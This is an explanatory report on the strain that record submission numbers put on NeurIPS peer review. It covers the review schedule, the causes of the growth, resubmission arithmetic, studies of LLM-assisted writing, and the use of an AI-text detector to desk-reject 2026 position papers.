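# NeurIPS 2025: 21,575 submissions and the strain on peer review

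## How NeurIPS reviews a paper

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is an annual conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 it received 21,575 valid submissions to the main track, its largest paper track, and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%. Five years earlier it had received 9,467. The organisers in charge of reviewing wrote in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that this growth makes the process "noisier", meaning less consistent from one paper to the next.

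The conference began in 1987. About 26,400 people registered for the 2025 meeting in San Diego and Mexico City, compared with 1,354 attendees in 2010 (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 meeting opens in Sydney on 6 December, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026). The programme includes invited talks, tutorials, workshops and an industry exposition, but its core is the presentation of peer-reviewed papers, which other researchers have read and judged beforehand.

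NeurIPS 2025 had three tracks for papers, each with its own chairs and criteria. The main track takes new research on machine learning and related fields, from optimisation theory to neuroscience. The Datasets and Benchmarks track takes papers that contribute a dataset or a standard test for comparing systems. It began in 2021, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The Position Paper track, new in 2025, takes papers that argue for a view on a pressing topic. Its chairs, Engelhardt and Gorman, reported 657 submissions in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (2025).

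In most sciences, researchers preview their results at conferences and publish them in journals. In computer science, the conference paper is usually the finished publication. Researchers submit a full-length paper, reviewers judge it, and the accepted version appears in the conference's proceedings. The usual justification is speed, since a journal may ask for several rounds of revision, whereas conference organisers must decide before the meeting. NeurIPS announced its 2025 decisions 18 weeks after the submission deadline.

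Machine learning has respected journals that accept papers on a rolling schedule, as NeurIPS (2026) noted when it announced the journal track of its 2026 meeting. The track is meant to give journal papers more visibility by letting their authors present them at the conference. It has 88 papers this year, compared with the thousands that come in through the conference's own review.

An acceptance can also help authors find jobs. The top AI laboratories recruit at NeurIPS, and a strong showing there can bring offers. Some authors are just starting their careers, and in NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) the organisers remind reviewers that the author may be a first-year graduate student submitting to a conference for the first time.

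### Who does the work

Reviewers are volunteer researchers who read a handful of papers, score them and write a report on each. An area chair (AC) oversees the reviews of a set of papers, leads the discussion of each one and recommends acceptance or rejection. According to NeurIPS's *2025 Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines* (2025), a senior area chair (SAC) oversees about ten ACs, steps in when one stops responding, and compares their recommendations so that similar papers get similar decisions. The program chairs (five in 2025) run the whole process and are responsible for the final decisions.

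All of them work through OpenReview, a web platform that holds the papers, the reviews and the messages between participants. NeurIPS moved to it in 2021, according to McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer's *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report*.

Many reviewers are also authors in the same year, partly by design. For each 2025 submission, the authors had to nominate one of themselves as a "reciprocal reviewer" of other people's papers (Koniusz, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Reviewing Initiative for NeurIPS 2025*).

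### One paper through the 2025 calendar

Suppose a doctoral student and three co-authors have found a way to train an image-recognition system on fewer labelled pictures. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* (2025) lists the dates they faced, and NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) gives the committee's schedule, which the organisers called tentative.

The student has to enter the title and abstract on OpenReview by 11 May. Anyone who misses this date cannot submit a paper, according to the NeurIPS (2025) FAQ. The four authors can edit the abstract for four more days, but they can no longer add or remove a name. The organisers may discard a submission whose abstract was only a placeholder.

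The full paper is due on 15 May. It may have up to nine pages of content, including figures and tables, followed by the references and a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and research ethics. Authors can submit appendices and code until 22 May, though reviewers need not look at them. The organisers may reject a paper at once, without judging the research, if it breaks the rules, for example because a co-author has no up-to-date OpenReview profile. This is called a desk rejection. While the paper is under review, the authors may not submit the same work to a journal or to another conference with proceedings.

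From 17 to 21 May, reviewers and ACs bid by marking the submissions they would like to handle. The organisers use the bids as one input in matching papers to people. On 29 May, each reviewer receives a set of papers and checks it for conflicts of interest and subjects outside their competence. Some papers are reassigned in the following week.

Reviewers then have five weeks, until 2 July, to write their reports. They may not pass the work to a colleague or student, because the organisers cannot check people outside the system for conflicts of interest. The AC reads the reports, asks reviewers to improve weak ones and sends reminders. Each paper needs at least three reviews of good quality. If the student's paper has only two when the deadline passes, the AC looks for an emergency reviewer between 3 and 9 July, and that person has from 10 to 20 July to write a report.

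During the rebuttal period, from 24 to 30 July, authors can answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They may report new results but cannot upload a revised paper, and the decision is still based on the original submission. Reviewers see the replies only after the period ends.

Two weeks of discussion follow. From 31 July to 6 August, reviewers and authors can write back and forth on the paper's page. From 7 to 13 August, the reviewers talk with the AC, without the authors. Reviewers who change their minds should revise their reviews and explain the change.

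By 20 August the AC writes a meta-review, a summary that sets out a recommendation and explains how the reviews, the rebuttal and the discussion led to it. The organisers advise ACs to look at the reviewers' comments more than at their scores, and an AC who wants to overrule a unanimous set of reviewers should write something as thorough as a full review. The AC and SAC settle on an initial decision between 21 and 27 August. SACs then take borderline papers, and those where the AC disagrees with the reviewers, to the program chairs between 28 August and 10 September. The student learns the result on 18 September. (For 2026 the organisers added a first meta-review before the authors respond, as they explain in NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026).)

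If a paper is accepted, its authors submit a final version by 23 October, with one extra page allowed, and present it at the conference, usually with a poster. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, an outside tally of the public record, lists 4,515 papers as posters, 683 as "spotlights" and 77 as talks. These add up to 5,275, which is 15 fewer than the official total.

NeurIPS then publishes the reviews, meta-review and discussion of each accepted paper, without the reviewers' names. Authors whose paper was rejected have two weeks to choose whether to make the same material public. Few do, and Paper Copilot's tally includes 251 rejected papers, about 1.5% of the 16,285 submissions that NeurIPS did not accept. Outsiders studying NeurIPS reviews can therefore see those of nearly all accepted papers but hardly any rejected ones.

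### The review form

A reviewer begins with a short summary of the paper, which should be neutral enough for the authors to agree with. The reviewer then assesses the paper's strengths and weaknesses and gives four sub-scores, for quality, clarity, significance and originality, each from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Quality means technical soundness, that is, whether the evidence or proofs support the claims. A paper can be original without introducing a new method if it yields new insight into existing ones.

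The reviewer also lists questions for the authors, ideally three to five, and should say what answers would raise or lower the score. Another field covers the paper's limitations and possible harm to society. The organisers ask reviewers to reward authors for being open about these, not punish them. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can flag the paper for separate ethics reviewers, who comment on it but cannot reject it.

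The overall score is a judgment of its own, on a scale from 1 to 6:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept | Flawless work with groundbreaking impact on at least one area of AI |
| 5 | Accept | Solid work with high impact on one sub-area, or moderate-to-high impact on several |
| 4 | Borderline accept | Solid work; the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject |
| 3 | Borderline reject | Solid work; the reasons to reject, such as limited evaluation, weigh more |
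| 2 | Reject | For instance, technical flaws, weak evaluation or poor reproducibility |
| 1 | Strong reject | For instance, results that are already well known, or unaddressed ethical problems |

The scoring scale has no neutral midpoint, so every reviewer has to lean towards acceptance or rejection, and the organisers ask reviewers to use the two borderline scores sparingly. Reviewers do not have to match the conference's acceptance rate and may recommend accepting every paper in a strong batch.

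Finally, reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 5 means that the reviewer is absolutely certain, knows the related work very well and has checked the mathematics and other details carefully. A 3 means that the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not check those details carefully. A 1 means that the assessment is an educated guess. The rules therefore allow a reviewer to call a paper technically solid without checking its proofs, provided that the confidence score reflects this. NeurIPS advises ACs that confidence scores may reveal more about a reviewer's personality than about the quality of the review.

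### Anonymity and the annual deadline

Review in the main track is double blind. Authors leave their names off the paper and code and refer to their own earlier work in the third person, so that reviewers and ACs do not know whose work they are judging. Authors do not learn who reviewed them. SACs and program chairs do see the authors' names, and SACs must watch for conflicts of interest that earlier checks missed.

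Anonymity is only partial because NeurIPS allows authors to post a preprint, a public version of the paper with their names on it, before or during review. Reviewers must not search for the preprint, but those who come across it by accident may continue the review. If a paper from a well-known laboratory has already circulated online, its reviewers may know who wrote it.

The NeurIPS main track has one deadline a year, and all the papers move through each stage of review together. A journal editor who receives twice the usual number of papers can let some of them wait, but conference organisers have to work to a fixed date. At three reviews per paper, 21,575 submissions would require 64,725 reviews by 2 July, before subtracting withdrawals and desk rejections.

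The later stages of the schedule have little slack. When authors found last-minute questions from reviewers after the discussion had closed, NeurIPS replied that it could not extend the period because so many people had planned their work around the schedule. ACs were to take into account that these authors had no chance to answer. A missing review in July can't delay the decision either, so someone else has to write a replacement within the 11 days set aside for emergencies.

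## How many papers were submitted and why the number grew

The NeurIPS main track received slightly fewer submissions in 2021 than in 2020, and nearly all of its recent growth came after 2022. Submissions passed 12,000 in 2023 and 21,000 in 2025. In 2026 they reached 30,709, more than three times the 2020 number, and the one-year increase of 9,134 was larger than the total for 2021.

NeurIPS gives the submission counts for 2020 and 2025, and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) gives those for 2021 and 2026. The 2024 count of 15,671 comes from RIKEN AIP (2024), a Japanese research centre that announces its accepted papers each year. For 2023, IntuitionLabs reports roughly 13,330 submissions, and subtracting the 987 that NeurIPS counts in the Datasets and Benchmarks track leaves about 12,343 for the main track. IntuitionLabs also puts 2023 at 38% above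 2022, which implies roughly 9,700 papers in 2022. That estimate is the least reliable number in the series, and it may include datasets papers.

| Year | Main-track submissions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | |
| 2021 | 9,122 | −4% |
| 2022 | roughly 9,700 (estimate) | |
| 2023 | 12,343 | +35% over two years |
| 2024 | 15,671 | +27% |
| 2025 | 21,575 | +38% |
| 2026 | 30,709 | +42% |

Submissions to the main track grew by 128% from 2020 to 2025, or about 18% a year on average. The yearly growth rate rose from 27% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

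The acceptance rate hardly changed as submissions grew. It was 25.8% in 2024, 24.5% in 2025 and 25.7% in 2026, when NeurIPS accepted 7,900 papers.

### Two misleading growth figures

Some press coverage understates how much submissions grew in 2025. MEXC's *Researchers say AI “slop” is distorting science, push for mandatory disclosure* (2026), a rewrite of a Financial Times report from around 1 February 2026, gives 9,467 papers for 2020, 17,491 for 2024 and 21,575 for 2025. The 2024 figure equals the sum of 15,671 main-track papers and 1,820 datasets papers, while the other two cover only the main track. Comparing the 2024 and 2025 figures therefore gives growth of 23%, when main-track submissions grew by 38%. With datasets papers included in both years, the total rose by 35%, from 17,491 to 23,570.

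The second error makes the growth look larger than it was. The Decoder wrote that submissions increased by "more than 220 percent" between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 count was 2.28 times the 2020 count, or 228% of it, but the increase was 128%. (A rise of more than 220% did come a year later. From 2020 to 2026 the increase was 224%.)

Researchers disagree about why submissions grew, according to MEXC's account of the Financial Times material. Some point to the number of people entering the field, others to heavy use of AI tools. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that moments of hype attract outsiders looking for fast results.

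### Other tracks and other conferences

In 2025 the Datasets and Benchmarks track received 1,995 papers. NeurIPS (2025) reported nearly 700 initial submissions to the new Position Paper track, slightly more than the 657 in the track chairs' earlier update. Together with the main track, they drew a little over 24,000 papers.

The datasets track grew by only 10% in 2025, after growing by 84% in 2024. Its chairs read this as a sign that the track is maturing. They had also tightened the rules on how authors must host and document their datasets, which may have discouraged some people from submitting.

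Two other large machine-learning conferences grew faster than NeurIPS. Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) rose 68%, from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, 2026). Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) nearly doubled, from 12,107 (RIKEN AIP, 2025) to 23,918 (RIKEN AIP, 2026). Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* puts ICML's 2026 total at "more than 24,000" and calls this more than double the 2025 number, but both claims are slightly too high by RIKEN AIP's counts. Together, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML received 45,285 submissions for their 2025 meetings and 74,152 for 2026, an increase of 64%. These totals include some papers more than once, because authors often resubmit rejected work to another conference.

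The number may be higher still for ICLR 2027, and by a wide margin. Arbuzov and colleagues, citing a *Nature* news story of 13 October 2026, write that submissions "look set to exceed 60,000". Five days before that story, Hiemstra (2026) gave the figure of 60,000 on social media, with a screenshot of a post in which Denny Zhou wrote that ICLR 2027 had received more submissions than all previous years combined. The table in the screenshot ends with 55,972, which the caption gives as the figure for 2026. ICLR counted 19,525 papers that year, so 55,972 is almost certainly the running total since 2013.

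A count of 60,000 would be about three times the 2026 number of 19,525, but it is provisional. The 2026 number includes only valid submissions in the correct format, so a final 2027 count on the same basis could be lower. Of the 2026 submissions, authors withdrew 5,042, the organisers desk-rejected 779, and only 13,763 received a decision (ICLR, 2026).

### More researchers

Growth on this scale across three conferences points to causes that NeurIPS does not control. The number of papers equals the number of researchers, times the average number of papers each appears on, divided by the average number of authors per paper. For example, if 10,000 researchers each appear on four papers, and each paper has four authors, there are 10,000 papers. Submissions can rise because there are more researchers or because each appears on more papers, while larger author teams reduce the number of papers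 if the other factors stay the same.

The number of people in the field has grown. Paper Copilot lists 90 papers for the first conference in 1987 and only 140 for 1994. Attendance rose from 3,852 in 2015 to 13,000 in 2019, then doubled to about 26,400 in 2025, according to NeurIPS (2025). Attendance is a rough measure of the field's size, since it includes recruiters and people who never submit, and it jumped to 22,823 in 2020 when the meeting went online.

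The field has also broadened. The 2025 program chairs describe people joining from backgrounds ranging from statistical physics to psychology. They also describe new topics becoming highly popular, such as large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT. For example, a psychologist who studies how language models reason can now submit that work to NeurIPS.

The organisers of ICLR make a similar argument about their own conference. In a September 2026 post explaining new limits on submissions, they wrote that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools were good enough to play a substantive part in it. The NeurIPS figures fit this argument less well, because main-track submissions were nearly flat until 2022 and ChatGPT appeared in November of that year. The timing alone cannot show whether authors' use of ChatGPT as a writing tool caused the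 growth, because ChatGPT also drew people and money into the field.

About 20% of ICLR's 2026 submissions, or some 3,900 papers, had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers say that conferences across the field have traced much of the recent rise in submissions to papers whose authors are not qualified to review. But ICLR received 7,922 more submissions in 2026 than the year before, so the 3,900 papers would account for only about half of the increase even if there had been no such papers in 2025.

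The measure is also imprecise. The organisers computed it by comparing author lists with the final committee, so it groups papers by experienced researchers who did not review that year with beginners' first attempts. Beginners are still probably common in the group. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers, and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers that had a committee member as an author.

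### More papers from each researcher

Evidence on output per person is thinner. A post on the forum CSPaper puts the average at more than 4.5 papers per researcher a year, twice the figure of a decade ago. The same post gives NeurIPS 2025 submissions as 25,000, which is too high even if all three tracks are counted, so its numbers need some caution. The average also depends on team size. If researchers appear on twice as many papers but each paper has 50% more authors, the total number of papers divided by the number of researchers rises by only a third.

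Extremely productive authors are too few to explain the trend. ICLR found that fewer than 0.2% of its authors had their names on more than 20 submissions in 2026. Even if each of them had 30, they would add only about 0.06 papers to the average per author. If the average has really doubled, most of the change must come from people who went from, say, two papers a year to four.

Researchers have good reasons to write more papers. ICLR's organisers point out that universities and employers use publication as a measure of quality when they allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing time, because the impact of research often becomes clear only years later. They add that growing competition for academic and industry jobs puts pressure on established researchers as well as newcomers.

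*What is the purpose of ACL conferences* (Reiter, 2026) describes the same pressure in computational linguistics, the study of language using computers. Researchers hear that they need "N papers in good venues" to start a doctorate, finish it, find a job or win promotion. Reiter suspects that much of the increase in submissions to the field's shared review system comes from people trying to meet such targets. This is one professor's unmeasured suspicion, but a short calculation shows how such targets could increase submissions.

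A doctoral student who needs one NeurIPS paper to graduate has a reason to submit several. If each submission had an independent 25% chance of acceptance, a student who submitted one paper would have a 75% chance of getting none accepted. That chance would fall to 32% with four papers and 10% with eight. Real papers differ in quality, so their odds are neither equal nor independent, but the incentive to submit more remains. The student does the extra writing, but each paper also needs three or more reviews from unpaid reviewers.

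The pressure to publish can start before the doctorate. In autumn 2026 the organisers of a "slow research" appeal in China asked university teachers not to judge applicants for graduate study by the number of their papers. 侯 (2026) reported in the newspaper China Science Daily that public opinion turned sharply within a month, which surprised Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. The article's title, *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, describes a group of undergraduates who cannot slow down.

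### Kevin Zhu and Algoverse

Kevin Zhu's company, Algoverse, charges students $3,325 for a 12-week online course in which it guides them through AI research projects and expects them to submit work to AI conferences. Many of the students are Zhu's co-authors. Futurism, citing The Guardian, reported that Zhu had more than 100 papers to his name in 2025 and that 89 of them were being presented at NeurIPS in December.

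Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, harshly criticized the papers. Zhu told The Guardian that they were team efforts under his supervision. He said he reviewed the methods and experimental designs and commented on full drafts before submission. He also said the teams sometimes used language models for copy-editing.

The numbers don't support Futurism's claim that people like Zhu are behind the "overwhelming volume" of submissions. Most of his papers went to workshops, smaller meetings attached to the conference that select their own papers, and workshop papers are not counted in the 21,575. Even if all 89 of his papers had gone to the main track, they would have made up 0.4% of its submissions. His case is evidence that students will pay thousands of dollars for a chance at a conference paper, and many more students with the same motive work in ordinary university groups.

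### Rejected papers that come back

Authors whose paper NeurIPS rejects in September can send it, revised or unchanged, to another conference or to NeurIPS the following May. Each time, it counts as a new submission and needs new reviews.

Organisers treat resubmission as routine. When the 2025 Position Paper track fell behind schedule, its chairs emailed authors to suggest that they prepare their papers for other conferences before the decisions came out. ICLR's organisers mention junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of good papers because earlier reviews were poor.

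NeurIPS does not say how many of its submissions are returning papers, but a worked example shows what is at stake. Suppose that a fixed share *r* of the papers that NeurIPS does not accept comes back the next year. Then

submissions this year = new papers + *r* × papers not accepted last year.

NeurIPS did not accept 16,285 papers in 2025. At its acceptance rate of 25.8%, the corresponding number for 2024 was about 11,630. Three values of *r* give these results:

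| Share that returns | Returning papers in 2025 | Returning papers in 2026 | Part of all 2026 submissions | Part of the 2026 increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,500 | 4,900 | 16% | 15% |
| 50% | 5,800 | 8,100 | 27% | 25% |
| 70% | 8,100 | 11,400 | 37% | 36% |

Resubmissions can therefore make up a large part of the workload without explaining much of its growth. Under all three assumptions, the number of new papers still has to rise by 43% or 44% in 2026, about as fast as the total. If a constant share of papers returns each year, every year's total is larger, but it grows only as fast as the number of new papers.

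Resubmission amplifies growth that has other causes. Suppose authors begin to submit 1,000 more new papers a year than before, the conference accepts a quarter of all submissions, and half of the rejected papers are resubmitted the next year. The conference receives 1,000 additional papers in the first year and 1,375 in the second, because 375 of the first year's papers are back. The annual increase eventually levels off near 1,600. Some of the resubmissions resulting from the increases of 2025 and 2026 are therefore still to come.

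The example is less reassuring if the share of rejected papers that come back changes. If 30% came back in 2025 and 50% in 2026, returning papers would explain about half of the 2026 increase. Outsiders can't check this for NeurIPS, which makes hardly any rejected papers public. ICLR publishes all its submissions, so researchers could trace returning papers there.

The example also leaves out papers that move from one conference to another, which probably matter more. Before the NeurIPS 2025 deadline, about 28,400 submissions to the latest rounds of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML had not been accepted. A year later the figure was about 48,000, a rise of 69%, because ICLR and ICML had grown so quickly. If one in five of these submissions went to NeurIPS next, it would have received about 5,700 in 2025 and 9,600 in 2026. The difference is 43% of the 2026 increase.

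The one-in-five share is an assumption, and a paper that failed at two conferences appears twice in the pool. On these figures, rapid growth at one conference can carry over to the next within months. The number of papers new to all three conferences would still have risen by about a third in one year.

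## How much AI-assisted writing added to the rise

People who blame AI for the rise in submissions may mean that authors use LLMs on their text, which doesn't necessarily add papers. Or they may mean that LLMs let the same authors write more papers because each one takes less time, or that LLMs produce papers that would not otherwise exist, including papers by people who could not have written one without help.

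To show that authors use LLMs, researchers need only a sample of papers and a way of recognising LLM wording. To show that LLMs raise output, they have to follow authors over time and compare those who start using an LLM with similar authors who don't. Showing that LLMs create additional papers is harder, because they must estimate how many papers people would have submitted if LLMs did not exist.

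Nobody appears to have published even a simple measurement of AI-assisted writing in the 21,575 main-track papers of 2025. Outsiders could not measure it properly because NeurIPS makes very few rejected papers public. The closest evidence comes from the detection company GPTZero, which found hallucinated citations in some accepted papers and judged that about half of those papers were AI-generated or used AI heavily (Fortune, 2026). Papers with invented references are not a representative sample of the conference. The rest of the evidence comes from preprints, other conferences and NeurIPS's smaller tracks.

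### How common LLM use is

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by September 2024 LLMs had substantially modified 22.5% of the sentences in computer-science abstracts and 19.6% of those in introductions, beyond correcting spelling and grammar. The group, based mainly at Stanford, analyzed 1.12 million preprints and journal papers.

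MEXC reports this result as up to 22% of computer-science papers, but the result is a share of sentences. If LLMs modified 22.5% of all sentences, the share of papers with at least one such sentence could be between 22.5% and 100%.

The researchers estimated the share of LLM text in each month's papers as a group, without judging individual papers. They counted how often words appear in papers from before ChatGPT and in text that an LLM produced for the study. For each later month, they then looked for the mixture of the two that best matched the new papers. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of LLM sentences and 3% of new sentences, the best match is 80% human text and 20% LLM text. The real estimate combines many words.

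The group tested the method on mixtures of human and LLM sentences in known proportions, and its estimates were off by less than 3.5 percentage points. For November 2022, when almost no one could have used ChatGPT, the method estimated 2.4% for computer science, which roughly indicates its background error.

The test does not cover every source of error. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) points out that two groups using this kind of method got estimates of 18% and 35% from the same computer-science abstracts. The results depend on which LLM the researchers use for the comparison text and what they ask it to do.

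Holzwarth and colleagues avoid the problem by not generating any text. They follow 379 words that became suddenly more common after ChatGPT appeared, and they extend each word's trend from 2018 to 2022 into later years. On the old trend, 33% of biomedical abstracts would have contained the word "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. Even if every LLM-edited abstract contained the word, LLMs must have edited at least a quarter of the abstracts to produce that difference:

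(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.25.

Combining evidence from many words raises the estimate to 89% of full papers in December 2025 and 77% for the whole year. A paper counts if any of its main sections shows signs of even light LLM use. The method also assumes that people's own vocabulary has followed its earlier trend, but researchers who read a lot of LLM text may be picking up its word choices.

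These are biomedical papers, but Liang and colleagues found heavier LLM use in computer science than in biology. By the NeurIPS deadline in May 2025, most main-track papers probably contained some LLM-edited text. We can infer little from this about how much LLMs increased the number of submissions, because an author who asks ChatGPT to tidy a finished paper would have submitted it anyway.

### Whether LLM users write more papers

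The main evidence on output is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. From January 2022 to mid-2024, the study tracked 168,553 authors who had posted preprints on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) or SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities).

The researchers could not ask these authors whether they used an LLM, so they inferred it from the wording of their abstracts. They compared each abstract with human-written abstracts from before 2023 and with versions of those abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They counted an author as an LLM user from the month of the first abstract that scored above a set threshold.

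Each adopter's monthly output before and after that point was then compared with the output of similar authors who had no such abstract. If non-users go from 2.0 papers a year to 2.2, an adopter would be expected to do the same, so an adopter who goes from 2.0 to 3.0 has written 36% more than expected.

The average gain was 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The researchers also split authors by name and institution, as a rough guide to who grew up speaking English. The smallest gain was 23.7%, for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. The largest was 89.3%, for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. The paper gives two figures for arXiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, 43.0% in the text and 37.7% in a figure caption.

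Briefly's excerpt from a *Nature* news story gives the 89.3% figure as one reason for the boom in ICML submissions, but the figure describes biologists. None of the study's figures describes typical NeurIPS authors, because the researchers left out the core subfields of AI to keep the field's rapid growth from distorting the result.

Kusumegi and colleagues state that they have not shown cause and effect. One difficulty is that a detector can identify researchers as AI users only if they post something. If a researcher finishes a large project and posts five papers in one spring, and ChatGPT polished one of the abstracts, the jump in output will look like an effect of ChatGPT.

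The detector is also more likely to flag productive authors because it checks more of their abstracts. If each abstract had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, an author with one abstract would count as an adopter 10% of the time and an author with eight abstracts 57% of the time. The study compares authors with their own past, which removes lasting differences between productive and unproductive people, but it can't fully remove the effect of a burst of activity that happens to coincide with the first detection.

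Other errors make the estimate too low. Authors who thoroughly rewrite LLM text escape detection and are counted as non-users, so their extra papers make the gap look smaller. The data also end before more advanced reasoning models came out, and the effect may have grown since.

Applying the arXiv average to NeurIPS gives a rough estimate of the effect of LLMs, assuming the average is entirely causal and holds for machine learning. If every author had used an LLM and written 36.2% more as a result, the 2025 main track would have received about 15,800 papers without LLMs. The remaining 5,700 would make up 47% of the rise since 2020, leaving more than half to other causes. If half of the authors had used one, the share would be 27%. Both results also assume that author teams stayed the same size and that submissions rose in step with preprints.

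### How an AI-text detector works

Organisers use AI-text detectors to judge whether someone used an LLM on a particular paper, which word counts across thousands of papers cannot show. These detectors are AI models trained to tell human writing from LLM writing. Most of the conference studies use one made by a company called Pangram.

Pangram's software divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A score of 100% means that the software flagged every window, but an LLM may not have written every sentence.

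A detector can miss AI text, and it can also flag human-written text, which is a false positive. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 22 of the 21,575 main-track papers of 2025 if people had written them all without AI. Pangram estimates lower rates for its own detector, 1 in 10,000 documents overall and 1 in 100,000 for arXiv papers (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). The first rate would mean about two wrongly flagged papers, and the second probably none.

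Whether 22 false flags is a lot depends on how many flags are correct. If LLMs had written 1% of the papers and the detector caught them all, it would flag 216 papers correctly and 21 wrongly, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong. If LLMs had written 20%, fewer than one flag in 200 would be wrong.

These error rates come from tests on purely human writing, so they do not cover a paper that a researcher writes in Korean and an LLM translates. The detector may correctly identify the English wording as an LLM's even though the ideas and argument are entirely the researcher's. Liang and colleagues also cite earlier work that raised concerns about how detection tools treat non-native English speakers.

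Pangram's earliest conference figures come from Emi (2024), *AI Conference Papers are Increasingly Being Written by AI*, which flagged 1.3% of NeurIPS 2023 abstracts, 4.9% of ICLR 2024 abstracts, and none from before ChatGPT. Emi describes this as almost fourfold growth between the two conferences, but the true growth was probably smaller. The NeurIPS sample probably consisted largely of accepted work, since so few rejected papers are public, and the rate among accepted ICLR papers was between 1.4% and 2.7%, depending on the category.

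### The audit of the 2026 position papers

NeurIPS has since used Pangram to reject papers. For the 2026 Position Paper Track, which had a different policy from the main track, the chairs required authors to write the paper substantially themselves, use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes to the main text, and declare how they had used it. The chairs argued that AI-generated text leaves reviewers with the work of checking it.

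The chairs then ran Pangram on all 969 submissions, and at the default setting, 273 of them (28.2%) scored 100% (NeurIPS, 2026). The chairs found this surprisingly high and scored several other groups of papers for comparison. One group was from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing whose papers resemble position papers. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so any flag on them would almost certainly be a mistake.

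| Papers | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more | Number scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position track 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS position track 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT 2025 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 204 |
| FAccT 2022 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 159 |

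None of the 159 older papers scored 50% or higher. A sample of that size can't confirm an error rate as low as 0.1%, because a detector that wrongly flags 1.9% of papers would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 159. But even at 1.9%, the detector would wrongly flag only about 18 of the 969 position papers, so chance errors on human text cannot explain 273 papers with a perfect score.

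A more serious worry was that Pangram might flag a 300-word window when an LLM had written only a small part of it. The chairs ran it again with windows of about 100 and 50 words. Shorter windows locate AI text more precisely but give the detector less text to judge. On ten papers that ChatGPT wrote for the test, the average score fell from 100% at the default setting to 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. The chairs chose the 100-word windows.

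With this stricter setting, the share of position papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to about 2.2%. The share scoring at least 50% fell much less, from 70.5% to 62.3%. The drawback is that only seven of the ten ChatGPT papers reached 90% with the stricter setting.

The chairs also tested how Pangram responds to different kinds of AI help, using a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers. They had an LLM proofread, polish and rewrite each passage, among other tasks. Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses but flagged clearly forbidden ones, such as a passage the LLM had written from a one-sentence plan. It never flagged passages that a person had begun and the LLM had finished if the LLM wrote 20% or less of the text. The chairs acknowledge that ten passages is a small sample.

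They desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of the total, normally without a right of appeal. The 178 fall into three groups:

- 77 papers scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80% and had other evidence against them. Either an author had another desk rejection, or an author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above that score.
- 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had left out the declaration.

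(A share of 12.7% at 90% or more would be about 123 papers, not 77. Some of the others may be in the second group.)

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without such additional evidence. Their authors had until 15 June 2026 to show that they had followed the policy. They had to provide an online copy of the paper with its version history and identify the versions from before they used AI, just after the most substantial AI edits, and at submission. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that a person had checked the text afterwards. An author who had pasted text between a chatbot and a file on a laptop might have no such history, though the chairs said they would consider equivalent evidence. The chairs published their post before the deadline, so it doesn't include outcomes.

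At least one rejected author objected in public. According to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*, this researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores from 24% to 69%. The researcher concluded that the scores were a poor basis for rejection, not that AI had written the papers. All the scores were below 80%, so the chairs' papers would have passed if their authors had declared some use of AI, but a paper at 69% would have failed if its authors had truthfully denied using it. The objection is therefore strongest against the 22 rejections at the lowest threshold, where the chairs treated a score as evidence that a declaration was false or deliberately omitted.

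### Papers that would not otherwise exist

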